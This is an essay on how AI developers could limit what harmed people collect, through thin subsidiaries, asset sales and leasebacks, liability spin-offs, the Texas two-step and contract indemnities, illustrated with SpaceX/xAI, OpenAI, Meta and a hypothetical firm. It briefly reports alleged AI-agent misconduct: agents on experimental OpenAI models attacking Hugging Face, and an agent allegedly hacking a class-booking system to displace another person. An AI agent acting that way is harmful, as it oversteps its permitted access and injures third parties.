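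SpaceX also disclosed its expected losses in court, which were more than $500 million in May (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Addresses Legal Risks Linked to AI Chatbot Grok in IPO Disclosure*). By August the figure was $354 million, for losses that SpaceX considered probable and could reasonably estimate (MLex, 2026, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*). The lawsuits involved privacy, patents and sexualised images made with Grok (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*).

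A reserve can shrink because a company has settled cases or because it has lowered its estimates. Recording a reserve in the group's accounts doesn't make the parent liable for its subsidiary's torts. A reserve also covers only probable losses, so it would not include a disaster with a 1% chance of happening.

A separate company still existed in late October. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing in London over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. The defence, dated 29 October, came from SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

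This LLC may be the renamed holding company from the merger agreement or one of its operating subsidiaries. TaxProf Blog inferred that the holding company had one subsidiary for the AI business and another for X. If the LLC is only the AI subsidiary, a plaintiff who wins against it can't automatically collect from X. Uncertainty like this may be why the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued two SpaceX companies.

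Ordinary business losses reduce the value of SpaceX's shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines xAI's results with the rest of the group's. The AI segment made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. But the LLC alone would owe a judgment against it, and SpaceX could decide whether to supply the money, unless the plaintiff also proved a case against SpaceX. SpaceX's $51.3 billion of cash in September was a group total, so it doesn't show how much the LLC could pay.

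Some creditors got guarantees from SpaceX or its affiliates, which the people in Grok's images never had a chance to ask for. The guarantees covered three leases of AI infrastructure worth about $20.2 billion, according to KFGO. SpaceX paid $885 million under these arrangements in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026, according to MEXC.

It is unclear whether xAI was thinly capitalized. At its sale price of $250 billion, it would have been one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, but Musk controlled both sides of the sale, and according to TaxProf Blog, no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair. Bond investors seem to have thought xAI was safer inside SpaceX, since xAI's five-year bonds rose from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar even though SpaceX did not take on its debts.

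### OpenAI's companies and the ones plaintiffs sue

OpenAI seems to have adopted its structure mostly to raise money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit company in 2019 to attract investors, and finished another restructuring in October 2025 that removed the caps on investors' profits. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), recounts this history, names five OpenAI companies, and alleges what each one does.

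| Company | Role, as Florida alleges it | Sued by California in November? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent that oversees the for-profit companies and publishes the rules for its models | Yes |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company, which builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT | Yes |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | No |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops ChatGPT commercially and manages subscriptions | No |
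| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core intellectual property | No |

If Florida is right, one company manages ChatGPT subscriptions and another owns the technology, much like Larkspur Agents and Larkspur Group. But that doesn't show that either company is short of money.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI disagree about which companies exist. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) treats OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo, which would make two of Florida's five defendants the same company. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) sued both OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI OpCo, along with the Foundation, OpenAI Holdings and Sam Altman. In an August subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) avoided this problem by defining "OpenAI" as six named entities plus all their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. That definition works for requesting documents, but a plaintiff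 seeking damages has to sue particular companies.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit accusing OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* names only the top two companies in OpenAI's structure, the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with a hundred placeholder defendants. The central allegation is that in July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California seeks civil penalties and a court order, so it makes sense to sue the companies that can direct the others.

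Someone seeking damages has reason to sue every company that might be liable, not just the parent. A judgment against the parent reaches its property, including its shares in subsidiaries, but those shares are worth only what remains after the subsidiaries have paid their creditors. Someone who wins a judgment against a subsidiary becomes one of those creditors and can collect from its assets before the parent takes anything as owner.

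The California case also suggests that a subsidiary that only sells finished products would not protect a developer from liability for harm caused by research and testing. The alleged attack came from that work, before any customer was involved.

### Companies run by AI agents

A future developer or user might be able to set up a separate company for its AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits, and it would need a secure digital certificate to take any legally valid action. Its human owners would have to be identifiable, so victims could trace a harmful agent back to a person, which some can't do now.

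An A-corp wouldn't ensure that victims get paid, because neither of its defining features, legal personality and a secure governance system, requires the owners to put in a particular amount of money. Owners could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, victims would depend on whatever the A-corp owned.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to be careful because AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and paying damages leaves them with less of both. But an A-corp with $50,000 would have as little reason to prevent $5 million of damage as any other judgment-proof company.

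They also expect badly governed A-corps to waste their resources, lose out to competitors and disappear. But competition could also favour thinly funded ones. Suppose each A-corp had a 2% chance a year of causing that damage and could halve the chance for $10,000. One that skipped the precaution would have more to spend on computing power than a careful rival. In a given year, only about one in fifty of those that skipped it would cause an accident, and the rest would carry on. An owner could also divide the same work among hundreds of A-corps, like the one-cab taxi firms that worried Easterbrook and Fischel.

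Scherer (2016) raised a similar idea a decade earlier in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, partly to limit liability. He thought ordinary product liability might discourage companies from building AI systems that learn, and that it might eventually make sense to treat such systems as separate legal entities and limit the liability of their designers and owners. Under either proposal, victims could count on payment only if the law required minimum capital or insurance.

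### Spotting a thin subsidiary, and why a developer may not want one

A thin subsidiary won't show up in the group's accounts, so an outsider needs the subsidiary's own balance sheet. The basic test is whether the worst harm it could plausibly cause is many times larger than its assets and insurance. Its dealings with the rest of the group can give further clues:

- It licenses its model and rents its computers from sister companies.
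- Its parent funds it with secured loans or regularly takes out its spare cash.
- Its lenders and landlords insist on a parent guarantee, which may mean that they don't trust it to pay on its own.

Healthy groups do all of these things too, so the clues mean little unless the possible harm is also large.

Developers would find it awkward to keep a subsidiary both thinly funded and separate from its parent. If the same researchers train the model, test it and fix it after release, the parent would struggle to argue that it played no part in a bad safety decision. Parents also tend to put their own name on the product, as SpaceX did with xAI.

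A parent that sells shares to the public also has to warn investors about its subsidiary's risks. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) quotes SpaceX as warning that Grok's "Spicy Mode" could lead to exploitative imagery and litigation. Plaintiffs could later cite such a warning as evidence that the parent knew how much capital the business needed. Regulators may also act against the parent. SpaceX disclosed that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations of its AI products, but The Jerusalem Post reported that it was unclear whether this meant all of SpaceX or only xAI.

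Guarantees make it more expensive for a parent company to let its subsidiary fail. If Larkspur Group had guaranteed $5 billion of computing contracts that were useless to it without Larkspur Agents, losing the subsidiary would cost it $7 billion instead of $2 billion. That is above the $5 billion at which monitoring becomes worth paying for under negligence, but below the $10 billion needed under strict liability. So the guarantee could prevent some accidents. It wouldn't increase what victims could collect, because Larkspur Group made the promise to its suppliers.

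Business customers also want a supplier that can keep its promises. SpaceX's AI segment signed cloud agreements worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE, and anyone signing a contract that large has good reason to ask which company would have to honor it. But customers mostly care whether the supplier could cover their own losses. A hospital buying Larkspur's agents might want a supplier that could cover a $50 million breach of contract, and Larkspur Agents, with $2 billion, easily could.

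## Moving assets away from victims, or claims away from assets

Larkspur could also stay a single company and own less. LoPucki (1996), in *The Death of Liability*, predicted that most businesses would end up doing this. He compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot. Courts can take only the chips in the pot, and no rule sets a minimum. He thought large companies had mostly left their property exposed because protecting it required expensive record-keeping and looked disreputable. Computers were making the records cheap, so he expected companies to move their property out of the courts' reach.

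### LoPucki's techniques

The simplest technique is secured debt. A company borrows against its property until it owes more than the property would fetch in a forced sale. The lender collects first, which leaves nothing for victims. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that New York taxi owners did something close to this in the 1990s. A medallion, the licence to run a cab, was worth about $275,000, but many owners had borrowed so much against theirs that a victim who seized one would get little from it.

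In a sale and leaseback, a company sells a building or machine and rents it back from the buyer. The company can keep using the property, but its creditors can no longer seize it.

Asset securitization applies the same idea to income. A company sells the right to collect future payments, such as its customers' unpaid bills, to a special-purpose entity, a company created to hold particular assets or debts apart from the rest of a business. The entity raises the purchase price by selling bonds, then repays the bondholders as the customers pay. Investors only have to judge whether the customers will pay, so even a struggling company can raise money this way. An AI developer could sell the payments due under its long-term contracts with business customers.

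LoPucki noticed that the last two techniques can be combined. A leaseback turns any asset into a source of rent, and a company can securitize rent. He imagined an Exxon that sold everything it owned, rented it back and gave the cash to its shareholders. This "Zero-Asset Exxon" would run as before but own nothing that the victims of an oil spill could seize.

### Selling the data centres and paying out the cash

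Suppose Larkspur is a single company with no debts and $30 billion of assets, made up of $28 billion of data centres and $2 billion of cash and other property. It sells the data centres to a special-purpose entity for $28 billion and leases them back. At this point, victims of a failure that causes $20 billion of harm would be slightly better off than before the sale, because they could collect cash without finding a buyer for a data centre.

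Then Larkspur pays the $28 billion to its shareholders. The same agents run in the same buildings, but victims now share $2 billion, or 10 cents on the dollar. They may get less, because a bankrupt Larkspur would also break its leases. If the new owner of the data centres claimed $3 billion for the broken leases, victims would get just under 9 cents.

| What Larkspur does | Left after secured lenders | Paid on $20 billion of claims |
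|---|---|---|
| Keeps the data centres and borrows nothing | $30 billion | In full |
| Sells them and keeps the cash | $30 billion | In full |
| Borrows $28 billion against them and keeps the cash | $30 billion | In full |
| Sells or borrows, then pays out $28 billion | $2 billion | 10 cents on the dollar |

So the payout itself deprives victims. The sale or loan matters because it makes the payout possible, since Larkspur can't give its shareholders the data centres and also keep running them.

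A company can hurt victims as much by spending its money as by paying it to shareholders. If Larkspur spent the $28 billion training a model that nobody wanted, the victims would be left with the same $2 billion. An AI start-up seems more likely to run out of assets this way than by paying a giant dividend, because start-ups mostly raise money to spend it.

### Is it worth the trouble?

In *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, Schwarcz (1999) replied to LoPucki that a company selling an asset to a stranger becomes harder to collect from only when it distributes the proceeds. Until then it is no poorer, because the buyer pays what the asset is worth. Distributing the proceeds can bring taxes, bad publicity, and personal or even criminal liability for the people responsible, and an outsider asked to help would want compensation for its own costs. Schwarcz therefore expected few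 such schemes between unrelated companies. He thought they were more likely between related companies, where the controlling company only needs to gain overall, but he believed existing law already policed those well enough.

Larkspur's numbers give his view some support. Under strict liability, cutting its assets from $30 billion to $2 billion would save its shareholders $260 million a year, the same as putting the agents in a thin subsidiary. That is only about 0.9% of the $28 billion it would have to move, so the scheme loses money if taxes, fees and more expensive financing cost more than that each year. Under negligence the saving is $60 million, or about 0.2%. Escaping liability for a rare disaster is therefore a weak reason to refinance a whole company. But a developer might sell its data centres and pay a dividend for other reasons, and then its victims would lose just as much.

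White (1998), in *Corporate judgment proofing*, tested LoPucki's prediction against data from Compustat, which covers almost all American public companies. He examined their secured debt, their assets relative to their liabilities, and whether they carried insurance, and concluded that LoPucki's story was "fictional". White accepted that some firms strip out their assets, as firms have for centuries, but he disputed the claim that large companies were doing it and pushing their competitors to follow.

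White's data are almost thirty years old, and his approach suits AI companies less well than it suited the companies of 1998. He concentrated on public companies because he thought few private ones could cause enough harm to matter, but OpenAI, which California is suing over the attack on Hugging Face, is private. A study like his can also miss a subsidiary with few assets, because group accounts combine its finances with those of the rest of the group.

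In a rejoinder to White, LoPucki counted "soft" judgment-proofing, which limits what victims can collect without reducing it to nothing. Larkspur would fit that description after its payout, because it would have $2 billion and no loans. That is plenty for ordinary lawsuits, and the company could look healthy on White's measures. Schwarcz's point about sale proceeds doesn't defeat the Exxon example either, because LoPucki's imaginary Exxon pays out the cash.

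LoPucki was wrong about the speed, at least so far. He wrote that "soon" nobody would have significant assets exposed to liability, but Exxon still owns refineries, and Anthropic went into its share sale with more than $120 billion in cash.

### How much a company borrows, and who ranks first

Secured lending isn't always bad for safety. Che and Spier show why with the example of an entrepreneur who has no money and needs $300 to buy a taxi medallion. The business will also bring in $200 of cash. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The chance of one is 20%, or 10% if the entrepreneur makes an effort that costs him $18. The effort prevents $100 of expected harm, so it is socially worthwhile.

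If the lender ranks ahead of victims, it can always take the medallion, so it runs no risk and charges no interest. The entrepreneur would lose his $200 in an accident. Effort saves him 10% of that, or $20, which is more than the $18 it costs, so he makes the effort.

If victims rank first, the lender loses everything in an accident and asks for about $333 back to cover the risk. This larger repayment leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose, since he keeps only $167 if all goes well. Effort then saves him only $16.70, which is too little for him to make it.

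But an entrepreneur who can borrow $300 from a lender that gets repaid before victims will borrow more. He can borrow $500 against the medallion and the future cash, spend the extra $200 at once, and have nothing left at stake. This is a smaller version of Larkspur's payout. The lender will agree to the larger loan because it still collects first.

Che and Spier propose a Limited Seniority Rule, under which debt up to a fixed limit would rank ahead of victims' claims and any further debt would rank behind them. With the limit at $300, borrowing more would not shield any more assets from victims, so the entrepreneur borrows $300 and takes care. They find that this rule works better than ranking victims ahead of all debt. It also works better than making lenders pay for the harm, which would raise the debt to $389 and leave the entrepreneur with only $111 to lose.

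A person hit by the taxi collects $200 under the limited rule, compared with $500 if victims rank first. But accidents are half as likely under the limited rule, so expected unpaid harm is $80 (10% of $800), compared with $100 when victims rank first (20% of $500).

That advantage depends on what care costs. If it cost $15, the entrepreneur would take care under either ranking, and victims would do better ranking first. If it cost $25, he wouldn't take care under either. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried had argued that lenders who ranked behind victims would also watch their borrowers more closely. Che and Spier reply that this overlooks how higher interest affects the borrower's incentives. For an AI developer, much would depend on whether a bondholder could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which seems doubtful.

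The entrepreneur also has to borrow because he has no money. Larkspur has $30 billion, so the case for letting lenders rank ahead of its victims is weaker. A limit on senior debt would have to cover leasebacks, or Larkspur could sell the data centres and lease them back instead of borrowing against them.

### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

AI companies already use special-purpose entities on a huge scale, mainly because data centres cost so much. Skadden's *2026 Insights* (2026), a collection from a law firm that works on such deals, cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that data centres, AI and the power for them will need at least $5 trillion. No single market can supply that much, so developers combine bank loans, bonds and outside shareholders. Skadden also lists less debt on the developer's own balance sheet as a benefit, but its list of benefits doesn't include protection from lawsuits.

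In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, not including the chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction and received about $3 billion in cash. It gave speed and flexibility as its reasons.

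Most of the money came from bonds. A special-purpose entity called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of them, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion worth, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta will rent the campus from 2029. It has committed to about $12.3 billion in rent and can leave after four years. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than a set amount, Meta may have to pay the difference. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. In March 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $46 billion.

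Someone who won a judgment against Meta couldn't seize the campus, because the venture owns it. They could seize Meta's stake in the venture, which Meta carried at $2.4 billion, and everything else the parent owns. The whole group had $195 billion of property and equipment and $58 billion of marketable securities. Its nearly $59 billion of long-term notes are unsecured, so the noteholders would share with victims instead of collecting first as they would under LoPucki's first technique.

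So Hyperion doesn't make Meta judgment-proof. It also differs from Larkspur's scheme in the most important step, because investors' money went into new buildings and the $3 billion went to Meta, not to its shareholders. But if Meta collapsed, the venture could claim unpaid rent, and perhaps the guarantee, alongside any victims.

Those promises are easy to miss, because Meta doesn't count the venture's debts as its own. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this accounting but flagged it as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgments in an audit.

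### xAI's rented chips

xAI's financing covers the chips themselves. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for its largest data centre, in Memphis. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, manages a vehicle of this kind. It financed $5.4 billion of computing hardware for an xAI subsidiary, with funds managed by Apollo leading $3.5 billion of the financing, according to de la Maza, in *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale*.

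The subsidiary, CTC, signed the three Valor leases that SpaceX guaranteed. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reported that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, wouldn't treat the deals as ordinary leases. On paper, CTC had sold the chips and rented them back. PwC thought CTC had kept effective control of them, which made Valor a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore recorded $9 billion of debt.

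A bankruptcy court would decide for itself whether these were leases or loans. If they were leases, Valor's vehicle owns the chips and CTC's creditors get none of their value. If they were loans, Valor would normally still collect first, but CTC's other creditors could share anything the chips sold for above the debt. That might not be much, because AI chips lose value quickly. Someone harmed by Grok would also need a judgment against CTC, and CTC may do nothing but hold the hardware.

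These leases are also hard to classify under Schwarcz's distinction between deals with strangers and deals among related parties. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and a close friend of Musk. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting expert, pointed out to Roytburg that SpaceX's prospectus describes its terms with Tesla as no worse than a stranger would offer, but doesn't describe the Valor leases that way. If the rent were too high, he said, the excess could work as a "disguised dividend". Money would then leave the group every month without anyone declaring a dividend. Nobody has shown that the rent is too high, and neither company answered Roytburg's questions.

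The sums are also modest for the group, since SpaceX had $102 billion of assets in March 2026, before it sold shares to the public. A victim with a good claim against the parent could collect from far more than the chips.

### Spinning off the liabilities

Moving assets becomes much riskier once people have been hurt. Courts can reverse a fraudulent transfer, which is one a company made to defeat its creditors, or made for too little in return while insolvent. Companies facing mass claims have therefore often tried to move the claims instead.

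Kerr-McGee, an American energy company, had a valuable oil and gas business and liabilities built up over about 70 years, including from wood-treatment plants and uranium mines. Starting in 2002, it moved the oil and gas business into a new company and left the old liabilities with its chemicals business, which became Tronox. It finished spinning off Tronox in March 2006. Within three months, another oil company, Anadarko, agreed to buy the new Kerr-McGee, which held the oil and gas business, for about $18 billion including debt. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

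Tronox's creditors and the US government sued to get the assets back. In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had meant to hinder creditors and had left Tronox insolvent. He put the damages between $5 billion and $14 billion. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion and paid in January 2015. About $4.4 billion went to environmental clean-up and most of the rest to people with injury claims.

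The spin-off did not protect the assets from creditors, though it delayed payment for nearly nine years. Creditors had a strong case partly because the liabilities were already decades old when the assets were moved. If Larkspur spun off its agent business before any failure, with enough capital to cover the losses it expected, future victims would find it much harder to show that Larkspur meant to cheat them.

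### Paying someone else to take the claims

A company can also sell its liabilities. An article about these sales in Skadden's collection is titled "A Win-Win for Financial Buyers and Mass Tort Defendants". The seller gathers the claims in a subsidiary, adds cash and any insurance, and hands the subsidiary to an investment firm. The buyer makes money if the claims cost less than the cash it received. In 2021 the manufacturer ITT put $398 million into the subsidiary that held its asbestos claims and transferred the subsidiary to a company backed by Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm.

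The claimants aren't a party to the sale. Suppose Larkspur expects $5 billion of claims from a past failure and sells a subsidiary that owes those claims and has $6 billion to pay them. If the claims come to $9 billion, victims get 67 cents on the dollar, and the buyer has reason to contest or delay every payment. If they come to $4 billion, victims are paid in full and the buyer keeps up to $2 billion.

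A specialist buyer may handle claims more cheaply than Larkspur would, and money in a dedicated fund is safer than money in a start-up that might spend it. But a sale can't release a company that committed the tort itself, because a debtor can't transfer its debt without the creditor's consent. A company can sell off the liability only if the claims are already against a separate subsidiary.

### The Texas two-step

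Under Texas law, a company can split into two through a divisional merger and choose which assets and debts go to each. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* explains how defendants have used this in the "Texas two-step". The company puts all its tort claims in one new company and its business in another, and then only the company with the claims files for bankruptcy. A funding agreement obliges the business to pay whatever the bankruptcy court decides the victims are owed.

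How much victims recover depends on that agreement. If Larkspur split itself this way after its $20 billion failure, and the half holding $30 billion promised to pay all the claims, victims could still collect in full. If it promised only $2 billion, they would again collect 10 cents on the dollar, and a court would have good reason to treat the split as a fraudulent transfer.

LoPucki worried about companies that shield assets in advance. A company uses the two-step after the harm, and can do so even when it has plenty of money. Companies like it because one court handles all the claims while the business stays out of bankruptcy. It disadvantages victims because the business's managers answer to shareholders and also choose who runs the company with the claims. Victims of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville, which went bankrupt itself in 1982, were better placed. A trust for them received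 80% of the reorganised company's shares, so they gained if the business did well.

Johnson & Johnson tried to settle claims that its talcum powder caused cancer through three bankruptcies.

| Filing | Money proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LTL Management, October 2021 | $2 billion at first | An appeals court ordered dismissal in January 2023 |
| LTL Management again, April 2023 | $8.9 billion | Dismissed in July 2023 |
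| Red River Talc, September 2024 | About $9 billion | Plan rejected and case dismissed in March 2025 |

The first case failed because the funding agreement gave LTL a claim on roughly $61 billion, so the appeals court found that LTL wasn't in financial distress and didn't belong in bankruptcy. A less generous agreement would have made the distress more convincing but the split harder to defend. The case still delayed talc lawsuits for about a year and a half.

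Johnson & Johnson created its subsidiary Red River only a month before Red River filed for bankruptcy, according to ElevenFlo. The bankruptcy plan would have protected Johnson & Johnson and other companies that weren't bankrupt from claimants who hadn't agreed to it. The Supreme Court had barred such protection in 2024, in the case of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Cadwalader, a law firm, reports that the judge refused to make an exception for plans that claim to pay victims in full. He also found irregularities in the vote on the plan.

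After that ruling, Johnson & Johnson (2025) went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts and reversed about $7 billion it had set aside. It said it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer trials in the previous 11 years. In July 2026, after plaintiffs withdrew their experts on what had caused the individual cancers in two test cases, the federal judge overseeing the cases ordered plaintiffs to show why the court shouldn't dismiss the remaining claims.

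Days later, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement of roughly 76,000 remaining claims, on condition that at least 95% of them are included. That is about $72,000 a claim before legal fees. In *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*, Chapman (2026) compared the total with the $9 billion in the rejected plan. The claimants' evidence had also got weaker, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were wrong to resist bankruptcy. The first payment is due in 2027, six years after the company created LTL.

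## Leaving deployment to other companies

Larkspur could also keep all its assets and let another company sell the product, as it did in the warehouse case. Developers have good reason to do this, because other firms know far more about running a factory or a hospital. But the company that victims find first may then be much poorer than the one that trained the model.

### Three ways to hand over a model

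The software firm bought interface access, which means that Larkspur runs the model on its own computers and the firm's agent sends it requests over the internet. The firm pays Larkspur a fee for this. Larkspur decides what the model refuses to do and can cut the firm off, while the firm decides which systems the agent may access and how closely people watch it.

A developer can instead license the model to a product company, which runs its own copy. The developer collects a fee, but it may not see how people use the model or be able to switch it off. The developer can still sue a licensee that breaks the terms, which it can't do to strangers who download freely published weights.

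In the third arrangement, a large firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, so it doesn't take over the start-up's debts. The start-up keeps its product, its users and any lawsuits.

| Arrangement | Who controls the safeguards | Who earns the revenue | Whom victims find first | Who probably has more assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface access | Developer for the model, deployer for the product | Deployer from customers, developer from usage fees | Deployer | Developer, if the deployer is small |
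| Licensed copy | Mostly the deployer | Deployer from customers, developer from licence fees | Deployer | Either |
| Moving staff and technology | Start-up for its existing product | Start-up from that product, large firm from whatever it builds next | Start-up | Large firm |

Victims could still be fully compensated under any of these arrangements. If a big carmaker put Larkspur's model in its cars, for example, the carmaker might have more money to pay damages than Larkspur.

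### What the contracts move

Developers use their standard terms to try to push losses onto deployers, partly through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, Anthropic covers claims that a customer's authorised, paid use of its models "violates any third-party intellectual property right". The customer covers claims related to what it or its users put into the model, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Under terms like these, Larkspur might pay if the software firm's agent copied someone's code, but it hasn't promised to pay if the agent spoils a warehouse full of medicine.

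The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement requires more of customers, who must cover any claim related to "Customer Applications", the products they build with OpenAI's models. As worded, this applies even if the customer broke no rule and the fault lay in the model. The agreement also protects OpenAI's "affiliates and licensors", which would include a sister company that owned the technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, tell users of its agents, "You are responsible for actions they take".

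The contracts also cap what each side can claim from the other. Anthropic's cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its terms exclude indirect losses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar cap, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which summarizes a later version, also describes a cap based on 12 months of spending. Neither company's cap applies to the indemnities.

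Suppose Larkspur is a single company with $30 billion, the software firm has $500 million, and the firm's agents cause a $20 billion failure. If the victims win against Larkspur, it pays them in full. It can then try to claim the whole $20 billion back from the firm under the indemnity, but it will get at most $500 million. An indemnity from a small company therefore covers little of a developer's loss in the largest disasters, when the developer would most want it.

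If the victims win only against the software firm, they collect 2.5 cents on the dollar. The firm could ask Larkspur to share the loss, but the cap would limit Larkspur's share to $60 million, and the exclusion of indirect losses might reduce it to zero.

Use restrictions differ in that they can prevent accidents. Anthropic requires its customers to decide where a human should review the model's output, and OpenAI forbids its customers from bypassing its safety measures. Both companies can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, and the software firm would lose its product if it were suspended.

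These rules can help a developer in court, since Larkspur could blame a software firm that ignored them. But banning a misuse also suggests that the developer foresaw it, and the power to suspend a customer suggests that it had some control. Both facts matter in Florida, for example, where a company can owe a duty to people it foreseeably puts at risk if it is in a position to control that risk, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

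### Why the warehouse owners aren't bound

A contract binds only the companies that agree to it. The warehouse owners never agreed to Larkspur's terms, so the $60 million cap doesn't limit their claim, and a clause making the software firm responsible for its agent doesn't settle whether Larkspur was careless. Larkspur would have little need for indemnities covering outsiders' claims if outsiders couldn't sue it.

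Product liability can also protect outsiders. In 1976, Florida's Supreme Court allowed foreseeable bystanders to sue under strict liability for defective products. The *Garcia* order also describes a 2022 Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, arguing that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product.

The contract can still hurt the warehouse owners indirectly. If the software firm goes bankrupt, its claim against Larkspur is one of its assets, and the owners share in whatever the claim recovers. The cap limits that recovery to $60 million on top of the firm's $500 million, which would raise what the owners receive from 2.5 to at most 2.8 cents on the dollar.

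A court might also find both companies liable. States differ on whether a defendant that can pay must cover the share of one that can't. Suppose a court put 75% of the fault for the $20 billion failure on the software firm and 25% on Larkspur. If each owed only its own share, Larkspur would pay $5 billion and the firm would pay its $500 million. Victims would get 27.5 cents on the dollar. If the law let victims claim the whole amount from either company, Larkspur would pay them in full.

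### Erdil's argument for suing the company that can pay

Erdil's *Liability regimes for AI* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers which company the law should hold liable. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if everyone involved can bargain easily and can pay what they owe, it doesn't much matter whom the law holds liable, because they will divide the cost among themselves by contract.

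Erdil's example is a school shooting. If gun shops had to pay for the harm, they could insist that buyers carry insurance covering any crime they commit. Insurers would charge risky buyers more or turn them away, and the people most likely to cause harm would therefore bear much of the cost. If only the shooter had to pay, this wouldn't happen, because most shooters own far too little to cover the harm. The law could require gun buyers to insure, but a thief would ignore that rule, and the shop would have no extra reason to guard against theft.

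He concludes that when a product could do enormous harm, the law should hold liable whoever is least likely to be judgment-proof, usually the largest company involved. That company can then bargain with the others.

Larkspur's monitoring costs $100 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected harm. Suppose the software firm were solely liable, under strict liability, and had $20 billion. It would pay Larkspur up to $200 million a year for the monitoring, so they could agree on a price such as $150 million. If Larkspur were solely liable instead, it would buy the monitoring itself. The monitoring happens either way, as Coase's idea predicts.

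But a solely liable software firm with $500 million would pay Larkspur at most $5 million for the monitoring, because it lowers the firm's chance of losing the $500 million by only one percentage point. Larkspur won't spend $100 million on monitoring in return for $5 million. The warehouse owners would gain from a deal, but they aren't part of the negotiation.

Having more deployers would not increase total spending on the monitoring. Forty firms of this size would own $20 billion between them, but each would be liable only for its own agents. If each created a fortieth of the risk, it would pay up to $125,000 for the monitoring, so all forty together would still pay at most $5 million.

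The law can hold both companies liable. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* proposes that the person who deliberately causes harm stays liable, while the seller covers most of the damage when it far exceeds that person's wealth. If Larkspur similarly had to pay whatever the software firm couldn't, the firm would have $500 million at stake and Larkspur $19.5 billion. The monitoring would be worth $5 million a year to the firm and $195 million to Larkspur, which adds up to the $200 million of harm it prevents.

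In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries from AI regardless of fault. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, has a rule for cases where the developer is insolvent.

For small harms, Erdil would instead hold liable whoever can most easily reduce the risk, often the user, because making the developer liable would only add bargaining costs. According to Axios, an Australian user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user can presumably pay for that harm. Erdil therefore thinks most disagreement about AI liability is really about how much harm AI could do.

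Erdil's rule would favour big companies. A large developer can spread the risk over more customers, and the cost of negotiating contracts and insurance is smaller relative to its size. Erdil accepts that the industry could become more concentrated as a result. If companies split up to escape liability, he suggests holding all the producers in an industry liable.

The assumption that the liable company can tell risky deployers from safe ones is weaker. Suppose one deployer's agents cause $1 million of expected harm a year and another's cause $9 million. If Larkspur can't tell them apart, it will charge each about $5 million, and neither will save anything by being careful. Larkspur can tell them apart more easily when they use its model through an interface, because it can look for signs of trouble in the requests it receives. With a licensed copy, it may learn of a problem only from the lawsuit.

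### Character.AI and Google

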